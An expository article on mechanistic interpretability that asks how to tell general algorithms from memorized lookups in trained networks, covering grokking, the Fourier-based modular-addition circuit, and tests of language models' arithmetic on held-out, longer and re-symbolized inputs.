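# Telling general algorithms from memorized lookups inside trained networks

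## What a lookup table and a general algorithm would look like inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers and adjusting each weight, many thousands of times, to make the network's answers less wrong. The trained network may answer very well, but the procedure leaves no record of how it does so. The weights may store the training examples, carry out a rule that also works on other cases, or do some of each. Finding out which is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

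Addition modulo 113 is a small, concrete example. To add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 this way, you add them as usual and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 20 and 30 give 50, while 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, few enough to check every one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 30% of these pairs and then worked out from the weights what the networks were doing.

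A lookup table stores separate input-answer pairs, with no computation shared between them. For this task, it would have one line giving 37 for (100, 50) and another giving 38 for (100, 51), and it would make no use of the fact that the two inputs are close. A general algorithm gives the right answer over a whole domain by using steps shared across inputs. One example is adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The two terms describe how an answer is produced. A table with all 12,769 lines is also always right, so someone who sees only the answers may be unable to tell it from the algorithm.

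A heuristic is a rule that applies to some inputs and only narrows down the answer. "If both numbers are below 20, the answer is below 39" is a heuristic for the modular task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a heuristic in Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. One of the model's internal units becomes strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. On "226 − 68", the unit raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also the scores of neighbouring numbers, so other heuristics have to narrow the answer further. Nikankin and colleagues treat a collection of such rules as a third possibility beside memorization and a robust algorithm.

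A task can also involve both rules and stored cases. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gives English plurals as an example: adding "s" works for most nouns, but a speaker has to memorize exceptions such as "children".

### The parts of a small transformer

Nanda and colleagues used a very small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Its input is three symbols: the first number, the second number and an equals sign.

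The embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Attention then moves information between positions. At the equals sign, each of four attention heads copies over a mixture of information from the first and second numbers, in proportions that the head computes. The next stage is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final matrix turns the result into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The numbers that pass through these parts are called activations. They change from input to input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

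Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, a number that is small when the network gives high probability to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. Nanda and colleagues trained a network that reached a loss of 0.00000024 on pairs outside its training set. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, so a weight stays large only if keeping it large lowers the loss. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights.

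A general algorithm can begin by looking up some property of each number on its own. In this design, the embedding is a lookup table with one row for each number, and Nanda and colleagues point out that part of the attention calculation also reduces to a table with 113 entries. Neither makes the network a lookup table for addition, because that would need a separate entry for each pair of numbers.

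A circuit is a subset of a network's components claimed to carry out a given task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a part of the network's graph of computations, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them. An ablation removes or overwrites part of the computation to see what depends on it. The investigator can set a component's activations to zero, or replace them with their average over many inputs, so that the component still contributes a typical amount but carries no information about the current input. When Nanda and colleagues set the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, much worse than blind guessing. When they set to zero a bypass that carries information around the MLP, accuracy did not change and the loss rose only to about 0.0000009.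 They concluded that an account of the network could leave the bypass out.

### Four marks of an algorithm

An algorithm should give right answers on inputs held out of training. With 30% of the pairs in training, a lookup table would have about 3,830 entries and nothing for the other 8,900 or so pairs, where a blind guess is right once in 113 tries. Accuracy on held-out inputs is the easiest evidence to collect because it requires no access to the network's insides, but for the same reason it reveals little about them. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, with one relying on brittle shortcuts.

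A more direct sign of a general algorithm is that many inputs share the same components. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the difference between a table and an algorithm "reduces to reuse". Its example is the carry rule in addition, which a person learns once and then applies at every digit position, for every pair of numbers. Researchers look for reuse by analysing the weights and by ablation. Damaging a shared step should spoil answers across the whole domain, while removing one table entry spoils only one answer.

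*Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, measures how sharply the loss over a whole dataset rises when the weights shift slightly in a particular direction. The loss rises clearly for directions that many examples rely on, but barely changes for directions that hold memorized content, because shifting those affects very few examples.

An algorithm that works in steps also has intermediate variables, partial results that it must compute before the answer. In the schoolbook method for the modular task, these are the plain sum and whether that sum has reached 113. A lookup table has no intermediate variables. To test for them, researchers can try to decode a partial result from the activations, usually by training a simple classifier on them. They can also copy an internal state from one input's run into another's to see whether the answer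 changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Both tests require a guess about what the variable is, and the obvious guess may be wrong. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, for instance, represent the two numbers as angles and add the angles.

The Google DeepMind team instead studied intermediate variables through a task with almost no rule to find, which was how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. Ablations led them to five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that do the recall, but they could not explain how those layers do it. Their explanation for this failure was that an intermediate state has nothing to represent in a pure memorization task. A useful intermediate state represents a property that many inputs share and that bears on the answer. If such a property existed, a network could use it to make good guesses about new athletes,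 and the task would no longer be pure memorization.

They add a caution that also applies to the arithmetic task. On any finite set of inputs, a neuron's behaviour is a list of numbers, one per input. For example, it might be 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Anyone can therefore describe any neuron as a lookup table, even in a network that generalizes perfectly, so such a description proves nothing by itself, and we need to check whether a better one also exists. The athlete example also weakens the simplest test for reuse, because ablating a neuron that contributes to the stored answers for hundreds of athletes can spoil hundreds of answers even when no rule is present.

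The last mark of a general algorithm is a description that does not grow with the number of cases. An answer between 0 and 112 takes just under seven bits to write down, so the full table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits. Doubling the modulus quadruples the number of lines in the table, while the algorithm stays the same except for the modulus itself. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) expresses this as a sum, L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D once H is known. Memorization, on this account, is the limiting case in which the total grows with the size of the dataset and not with the complexity of the regularities behind it. The corresponding evidence is a measure of description length, which researchers have to estimate because they cannot read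 a network's shortest description off its weights.

Whether a short description is evidence of an algorithm depends on the data as much as on the network. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) starts with the ordinary case, in which a straight line separates two classes of points. A fixed number of bits describes the line, while a table of the points grows in proportion to their number. The paper then examines networks that memorize the connections of a graph, a task with no redundancy to exploit. On some simple graphs of any size, a solution that arranges the nodes in a geometric layout differs in size by at most a factor of about two from one that stores each connection separately. So a short description is evidence of an algorithm only when the task has a regularity that makes a short algorithm possible.

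Heuristics share some features of a general algorithm. The unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 is used in many subtractions, and it would help with one that was absent from training. But the network needs more such units as the range of answers grows, and no single unit determines an answer. A network can therefore show some reuse, or be fairly accurate on new inputs, without containing a general algorithm.

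### Grokking

The transformer described above has about 226,000 weights, which is ample room to store 3,830 training pairs. Nothing obliges it to find the rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described networks that first memorized and then, long afterwards, generalized. (The work was done at OpenAI, and Power and colleagues (2021) had presented an earlier version at a workshop.)

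Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on part of the table of an operation, such as modular addition or division, and tested it on the blank cells. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4, for example, only from the equations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They used the term "grokking" for cases like this, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data perfectly.

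The delay was longer when the network trained on less of the table. For networks learning to compose permutations of five objects from around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of training data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the gap between the two curves mostly closed. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalized within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table. They fitted the training cells and, as far as Power and colleagues could tell, only memorized them.

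Of all the changes Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped generalization the most, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. It is less clear whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure in training towards simpler solutions), yet Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for the million-step run, to show how late generalization can begin. The set-ups differ in that Nanda and colleagues computed each update from all the training pairs, whereas Power and colleagues mostly used random batches, and found that this kind of noise helps generalization.

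Delayed generalization, or grokking, is not by itself a sign that an algorithm has formed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which has no hidden layers where a circuit could form. Training and test accuracy curves show that a model generalized late, but showing what changed inside it takes separate evidence.

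Small arithmetic tasks became the standard place to gather that evidence because the same network first memorizes its training pairs and later learns a general algorithm. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the network had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through those pairs), but its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about epoch 10,000. Its architecture, training pairs and perfect score on those pairs were the same at both times. Investigators can therefore check a proposed test for algorithms by applying it to the network at both times, and the test fails if it gives the same result.

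## How far accuracy on unseen inputs can settle the question

A good score on held-out inputs rules out a pure lookup table but not heuristics. How much more we can learn from the score depends on how the held-out inputs differ from the training inputs.

| Held-out inputs | What a high score rules out | What can still pass | Other causes of a low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of the same cases (random split) | Storage of separate pairs | Interpolation, heuristics | Too little training data |
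| A chosen class of cases (structured split) | Heuristics that fail on that class | Heuristics that fail elsewhere | Training gave no hint of how that class behaves |
| Inputs longer than any in training | Methods that work only at the trained lengths | A method that breaks at a still greater length | Small slips that add up |
| The same rule in new symbols or conditions | Methods that work only in the familiar notation | Practice on the "new" notation during training | Trouble reading the input |

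### Random and structured splits

Suppose a network trains on a random 80% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and 52 + 31 is not among them. The training set probably includes 51 + 31 = 82 and 53 + 31 = 84, which average to the right answer. If either is missing, three other pairs of neighbours give the same average, such as 52 + 30 and 52 + 32. Away from the edges of the table, at least one complete pair is in the training set about 98% of the time. A network that stored its training sums and averaged neighbours, without carrying digits, would therefore pass a test on the held-out sums.

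The modular-addition experiments left less room for this, because the network could not average neighbours until it had learned which numbers were neighbours.

Heuristics can also do well on a random split. Language models write a sum from left to right, so they must predict each carry before writing the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that they look only one column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on columns further right, which the heuristic ignores. Random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and a guess is then right about half the time, so the heuristic gets about 95% of carries right.

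A structured split can expose it. In 247 + 358 the tens add up to 9 and the units send a carry into them, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and a model that guesses "no carry" writes 5. A test made up only of such sums would catch that model every time. It would not catch a model that looks two columns ahead, which fails only on longer chains of carries. Each structured split removes the particular heuristic that somebody thought of. (Researchers can also hold inputs out of an analysis, to check whether a proposed circuit works on them.)

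### Longer inputs

A high score on adding 20-digit numbers is more informative than a high score on short sums, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to store, and long sums can contain long chains of carries. A low score is harder to interpret, because a system may follow the right procedure and still make mistakes.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several language models, most of them from 2025, 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were at "close carries", columns that add up to 9 or 10: it carried on a 9 or failed to carry on a 10. The mistakes largely fitted a model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum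 with n of them is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries, so if p were 1%, such a sum would be right about 83% of the time.

These errors do not clearly distinguish between the two explanations. They look like a general rule carried out unreliably, but the one-column lookahead also goes wrong only at close carries.

### The same rule in new conditions

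*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that language models depended on familiar cases. It tested GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, on tasks including arithmetic and unit conversion, and compared their accuracy with how often the terms in each question occurred in the Pile. In some cases the models were over 70 percentage points more accurate on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth. A rule for addition should work equally well on common and rare numbers, so the gap suggests memorized cases. It could also arise if the models represented rare numbers poorly.

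Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks and wrote one or more "counterfactual" versions of each, which kept the procedure the same but changed the conditions. In the chess task, for example, they swapped the knights and bishops. For arithmetic, they used two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Addition in base 9 carries at nine, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

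A model might fail because it ignored the words "base 9". To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the next whole number after a given one, which in base 9 means answering 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks across the tasks but still did consistently worse on the altered versions. Some models' accuracy on addition fell from near-perfect to near-zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Showing the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base ten, but the benefit was levelling off and the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

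These models are now old, but the study's design and its cautious interpretation of the results are still useful. The models scored above chance on most altered tasks, and those that were better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also pointed out that base 11 has an extra digit and that base-9 sums tend to be longer, either of which could make the altered task harder for reasons unrelated to memorization.

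In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) built 100,000 sums of numbers up to 20 digits long and changed only the symbols, replacing each digit with an arbitrary letter. The prompt gave the complete addition table for the ten letters, instructions for carrying, and two worked examples.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
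| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.16% | 55.99% |

Yan and colleagues describe this as a collapse to 7.5% or less, which is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not of the other three models. They conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule. They also report 1,771 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B consistently got a sum right in one order and wrong in the other.

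One fine-tuning experiment directly compares testing on a random split with testing on new symbols. After further training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved from 83% to 97% accuracy on ordinary sums, but its accuracy on sums written with letters fell from 0.58% to zero. The improvement did not carry over to the new notation.

### Trouble reading the input

A model can have learned to add and still fail because its input obscures the numbers. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often cover several characters, so the input may hide the individual letters in a string such as "dcce". *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports that performance changed dramatically with how the input was divided into tokens, even though the task stayed the same.

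Bie and colleagues' tests of long sums provide more direct evidence. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were misalignments, in which the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted a few places. An answer counted as a misalignment only if it matched at least the first six digits of the correct sum of the shifted numbers, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. So the model often added the misaligned numbers correctly, at least for the first six digits. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three.

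In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) separated recognising a sum from computing it. They gave GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models a dictionary in which words stood for digits and signs, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071 =. GPT-4o always recognised that it had a sum to do. With sentences like this, the reasoning model o1 sometimes answered the question about France instead, and we can't infer from this failure whether o1 can add.

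Trouble reading the symbols does not explain every failure. Yan and colleagues also swapped digits for other digits, which Qwen2.5-7B had no difficulty reading in ordinary sums. On sums of up to three digits, it scored 55% with letters and 1.3% with swapped digits. The usual meaning of each digit may have interfered, or the model's knowledge of addition may have been tied to those particular digits. The model's answers alone cannot distinguish these explanations. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) nevertheless cites failures with unfamiliar symbols as support for the view that language models add by heuristics. Deciding whether they do requires evidence from inside the models.

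### Correct solutions that skip the steps

Some researchers check a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a study of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, in which models that produced the right grid often failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it. The paper concludes that a correct output is not evidence that a model applied a rule.

A model that doesn't follow the expected steps may still be using a different correct procedure. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. A light switch is an example, since each press changes it from "on" to "off" or back. The obvious way to find its state after T presses is to follow all T changes. A quicker way is to count the presses and check whether the total is odd.

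The paper proves that such shortcuts exist very widely. "Shortcut" here means a solution with fewer sequential steps, not a misleading cue that happens to work on the training data. A transformer can replace T sequential steps with one pass through far fewer than T layers, because attention handles all positions at once. For some automata, the number of layers does not grow with T. In experiments, ordinary training found these solutions.

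Carrying is also an automaton, with the two states "carry" and "no carry". A person works through the columns from the right, but the carry into any column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. There is a carry if those digits add up to 10 or more, and none if they add up to less or if no such column exists. This rule is correct for every sum of two numbers, but someone searching a network for column-by-column carrying might miss it. It differs from the one-column lookahead only in how many columns it can check, so the two agree on most random sums.

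### Exact long arithmetic in 2026

The strongest current models make few mistakes on tests that earlier models failed. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems each on 31 October 2026, with 20 at each length. The models had up to 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer combined, and Mohsenvand mentions no calculator or code tool when describing the set-up.

| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
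| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 120 of 120 |

Many of the failures are weak evidence about arithmetic ability. Gemini ran out of tokens on 8 of its 11 failed 1,000-digit sums, and DeepSeek on 17 of 18. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Each model attempted each problem only once, so differences of a few problems mean little. We also can't attribute the improvement since *AI-rithmetic* to better models alone, because Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, while these models had room to write out their working.

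Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, affects short problems most. There are only 8,100 ways to multiply two two-digit numbers, and a model could have seen all of them. It cannot have stored the sums of random 1,000-digit numbers, but it may have been trained on other sums of that length, and companies do not generally publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a 1,000-digit sum tests a model beyond its training lengths or only on new sums of a familiar length, as a random split would. Where a task has few natural examples, researchers can write new ones. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) did this for judgments about rule-breaking, using stories that were not online until after the models' training cut-off.

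Testing has limits even when the training data is perfectly known. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can certify every model that rereads its own earlier steps. The proof combines a correct lookup table with one attention head that raises the score of a wrong answer. After n tokens, k of which are inputs to the calculation, the head adds 4Rk/(eᶜ + n) to that score, where R is the correct answer's lead and c is a setting of the head. If the longest test has M tokens, choosing eᶜ = 3M + 5 keeps the addition below R on every test but lets it exceed R on some longer input. Nobody has reason to think that real models contain this head, but passing the tests cannot rule it out.

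Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by giving the network only three cells of a written calculation at a time. The network returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and ordinary code writes them down and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 inputs can occur. Mohsenvand checked them all, which guarantees correct answers at any length as long as the surrounding code is right, and the system solved all 220 problems. But the network had trained on every one of those inputs, so it may be only a lookup table with 2,446 rows. The system as a whole still carries out a general algorithm, because the code applies the network repeatedly.

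## Reading a rule from the weights of a small transformer

When tests of a network's answers cannot show whether it holds a rule or a lookup table, we have to look for evidence in its weights. We can write out any network as one enormous formula, but as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, that formula would not explain the network's behaviour. We need a much shorter description that still predicts what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found one for their small transformer trained on addition modulo 113.

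### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, with each step equal to 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. Adding 100 and 50 means turning through 100 steps (318.6 degrees) and then 50 more (159.3 degrees), for a total of 477.9 degrees. A full turn ends where it began, so this is the same position as 117.9 degrees, which is 37. Removing the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113 from 150.

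Networks work with weighted sums and have no built-in operation for rotating a point around a circle, so the algorithm stores each position as a cosine and a sine, the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. If w is one step around the circle, 2π/113 radians, the embedding can store cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and likewise for b, because it has a separate row for every number.

Next, the network needs the coordinates of a + b. Two standard identities give them:

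cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

(The paper's summary of the algorithm misprints the first identity, with cos(wa) multiplied by itself. The correct form appears later in the paper.)

For 100, the cosine is 0.75 and the sine is −0.66. For 50, they are −0.94 and 0.35. The identities give a cosine of −0.47 and a sine of 0.88, which are the coordinates of 37.

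Finally, the network has to turn these coordinates into a score for each candidate answer c. It uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so they can be part of the output weights, and this step is just a weighted sum. Candidate 37 scores 1 and all others score less, because 150 − 37 is 113, exactly one full turn.

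### Why the network needs several frequencies

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. Here 37 scores 1, while 36 and 38, each one step away, score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. A network could widen the gap by multiplying all its scores, but it would need a multiplier of about 6,500 for 37 to lead by 10, which would make 37 about 22,000 times as probable as 38. Weight decay penalizes such large weights.

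The network instead uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, adding one to a number moves it k steps around the circle, so w becomes 2πk/113. At frequency 14, the numbers 37 and 38 are 14 steps apart, and 38 scores only 0.71. But because 113 is prime, each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the same 113 positions, so some other candidate still ends up next to the right answer and nearly ties with it. Eight moves of 14 steps make 112, one short of a full turn, so 29 and 45, which are each eight away from 37, now score 0.998.

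Combining frequencies does remove it. At frequency 35, the candidate 45 lies almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99, which cancels its high score at frequency 14. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, with the five counted equally, some of the scores are:

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
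| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The right answer leads every wrong candidate by at least 2.41, with 53 and 21 tied for closest. A multiplier of only about 4 is now enough to raise that lead to 10. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but there too only the right answer gets the maximum score at every frequency.

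### Evidence from the weights and neurons

The main tool for finding this algorithm was the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 waves of different frequencies, each with a cosine part and a sine part. Describing a list with no particular structure takes all 56. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding, they found only six sizeable frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them.

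The same five frequencies appear at the other end of the network, in the output map that turns the neurons' activations into scores. This map could combine up to 113 independent patterns, but ten account for almost all of it, so its rank is approximately 10. The ten patterns are the cosine and sine of each key frequency, and subtracting them leaves a remainder with less than 0.55% of the size of the original matrix.

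A separate weighted sum of neuron activations determines how strongly each of the ten patterns contributes to the scores. If the network uses the algorithm, these sums should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues computed the sums for every pair of inputs and found that the predicted functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance across pairs. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is close to the identity for cos(w(a + b)), where the two terms have equal size and opposite sign.

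Most individual neurons also follow simple formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group's output weights consist almost entirely of waves of that group's frequency. For example, 44 neurons work at frequency 14 and contribute to the scores only through waves of that frequency.

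These patterns could be present without the network depending on them, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. When they kept only the part of the neuron activations that lies along the ten output directions, the loss halved, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000012. When they removed that part and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that blind guessing gives. They also removed frequencies from the scores one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. (They later adapted these ablations into two measures of progress during training, called restricted and excluded loss.)

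The algorithm's formula, a sum of five cosines with one fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's approximately 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair). Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on held-out pairs to about a fifth of its original value, so the 5% that the formula misses does not help the network answer correctly.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting points also used the algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies, which varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues report variations of the algorithm in every network that generalized after training with weight decay, including networks with two layers and networks for other moduli. The fit was less close in one network trained on 80% of the pairs, where they found only two key frequencies and the cosine formula explained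 only 64% of the variance in the scores.

### Why this counts against a lookup table

The output map alone does not rule out a table, because a table could store, for each pair, the ten coordinates of the right answer on the five circles. The output map and the ten weighted sums that feed into it would then look the same.

The neurons are harder to explain as a lookup table, because a table's entries can change one at a time. A quadratic formula in four quantities (the sine and cosine of each input) has at most 15 coefficients, which determine the neuron's activation on all 12,769 input pairs. Changing any one coefficient changes the activation on nearly every pair. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Almost all of what these neurons contribute to the model's performance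 therefore comes from calculations that apply to every pair.

That replacement left the other 79 neurons unchanged, and they could have been storing individual cases. In a stricter test of the whole layer, Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the activations that vary as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%. So if the neurons still stored individual cases, removing them improved the network's predictions.

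The evidence shows which waves enter the MLP and which come out, but not how the MLP turns the input waves into the output waves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that earlier work described this layer only by running it on every possible input. They call this a null interpretation because listing a layer's outputs for every input doesn't explain how the layer works.

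### How the network multiplies

The trigonometric identities for a + b require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but an MLP neuron cannot multiply two inputs directly. It only sums its weighted inputs and sets negative sums to zero (an operation called ReLU).

Attention can multiply, because it scales the information it copies by proportions that themselves depend on the input. Suppose a head copies cos(wa) from the first number and cos(wb) from the second. In the trained network, the proportion of attention on the first number is close to a half plus a wave-shaped correction. In simplified form, it is 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), where α is a constant, and the second number gets the rest. The head's output is then

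0.5(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

Expanding the square produces the term −2α cos(wa)cos(wb), which contains the product that the identity needs.

Later papers tend to credit attention with the multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls attention's ability to multiply crucial to the algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the original work the same way. But the appendix by Nanda and colleagues shows that only two of the four heads form products, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two mainly amplify the waves from the embedding, so the MLP seems to form the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which describes the same algorithm in a transformer that learned modular multiplication, also attributes the products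 to the attention and MLP layers together.

An MLP can multiply two numbers using squares, since 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². A few ReLU neurons can approximate a square with connected line segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs an approximation from eight neurons that stays within 1/49 of z² for every z between −1 and 1. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish whether training finds them.

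He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out what training does find in a network without attention. Most of their experiments used addition modulo 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron computes cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the neuron's phase, a fixed offset that differs between neurons. Suppose for the moment that the neuron then squares this sum. The result includes the term

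2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

So a + b appears, but with twice the neuron's phase added. He and colleagues found that the neuron's output weights follow cos(wc + 2φ). Multiplying this by cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) gives half of cos(w(a + b − c)) plus half of cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ). The first term is the score the algorithm needs, and it is the same for every neuron. The second term depends on φ, and because the phases are spread evenly around the circle, it cancels when the network adds up many neurons.

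The squares of the separate terms don't cancel, and they leave two false peaks, at twice each input. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, these would be at 87 and 100. He and colleagues prove that, with squaring and a full set of frequencies, the false peaks are half as high as the true one, so the highest peak is still at the right answer.

The network's neurons use ReLU rather than squaring, but ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x terms cancel across the evenly spread phases, and |x|, like x², is the same for x and −x. He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in a trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about what guessing among 23 answers would give. This is good evidence that the multiplication comes from the symmetric part of ReLU.

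*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the phases line up. It uses the statistics of the training pairs to derive how the weights change early in training. To a good approximation, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the others. As one frequency grows to dominate a neuron, its output phase approaches the sum of the two input phases, which is twice the input phase when both inputs share the same weights. The derivation assumes small starting weights and a smooth activation function, so it does not directly cover ReLU.

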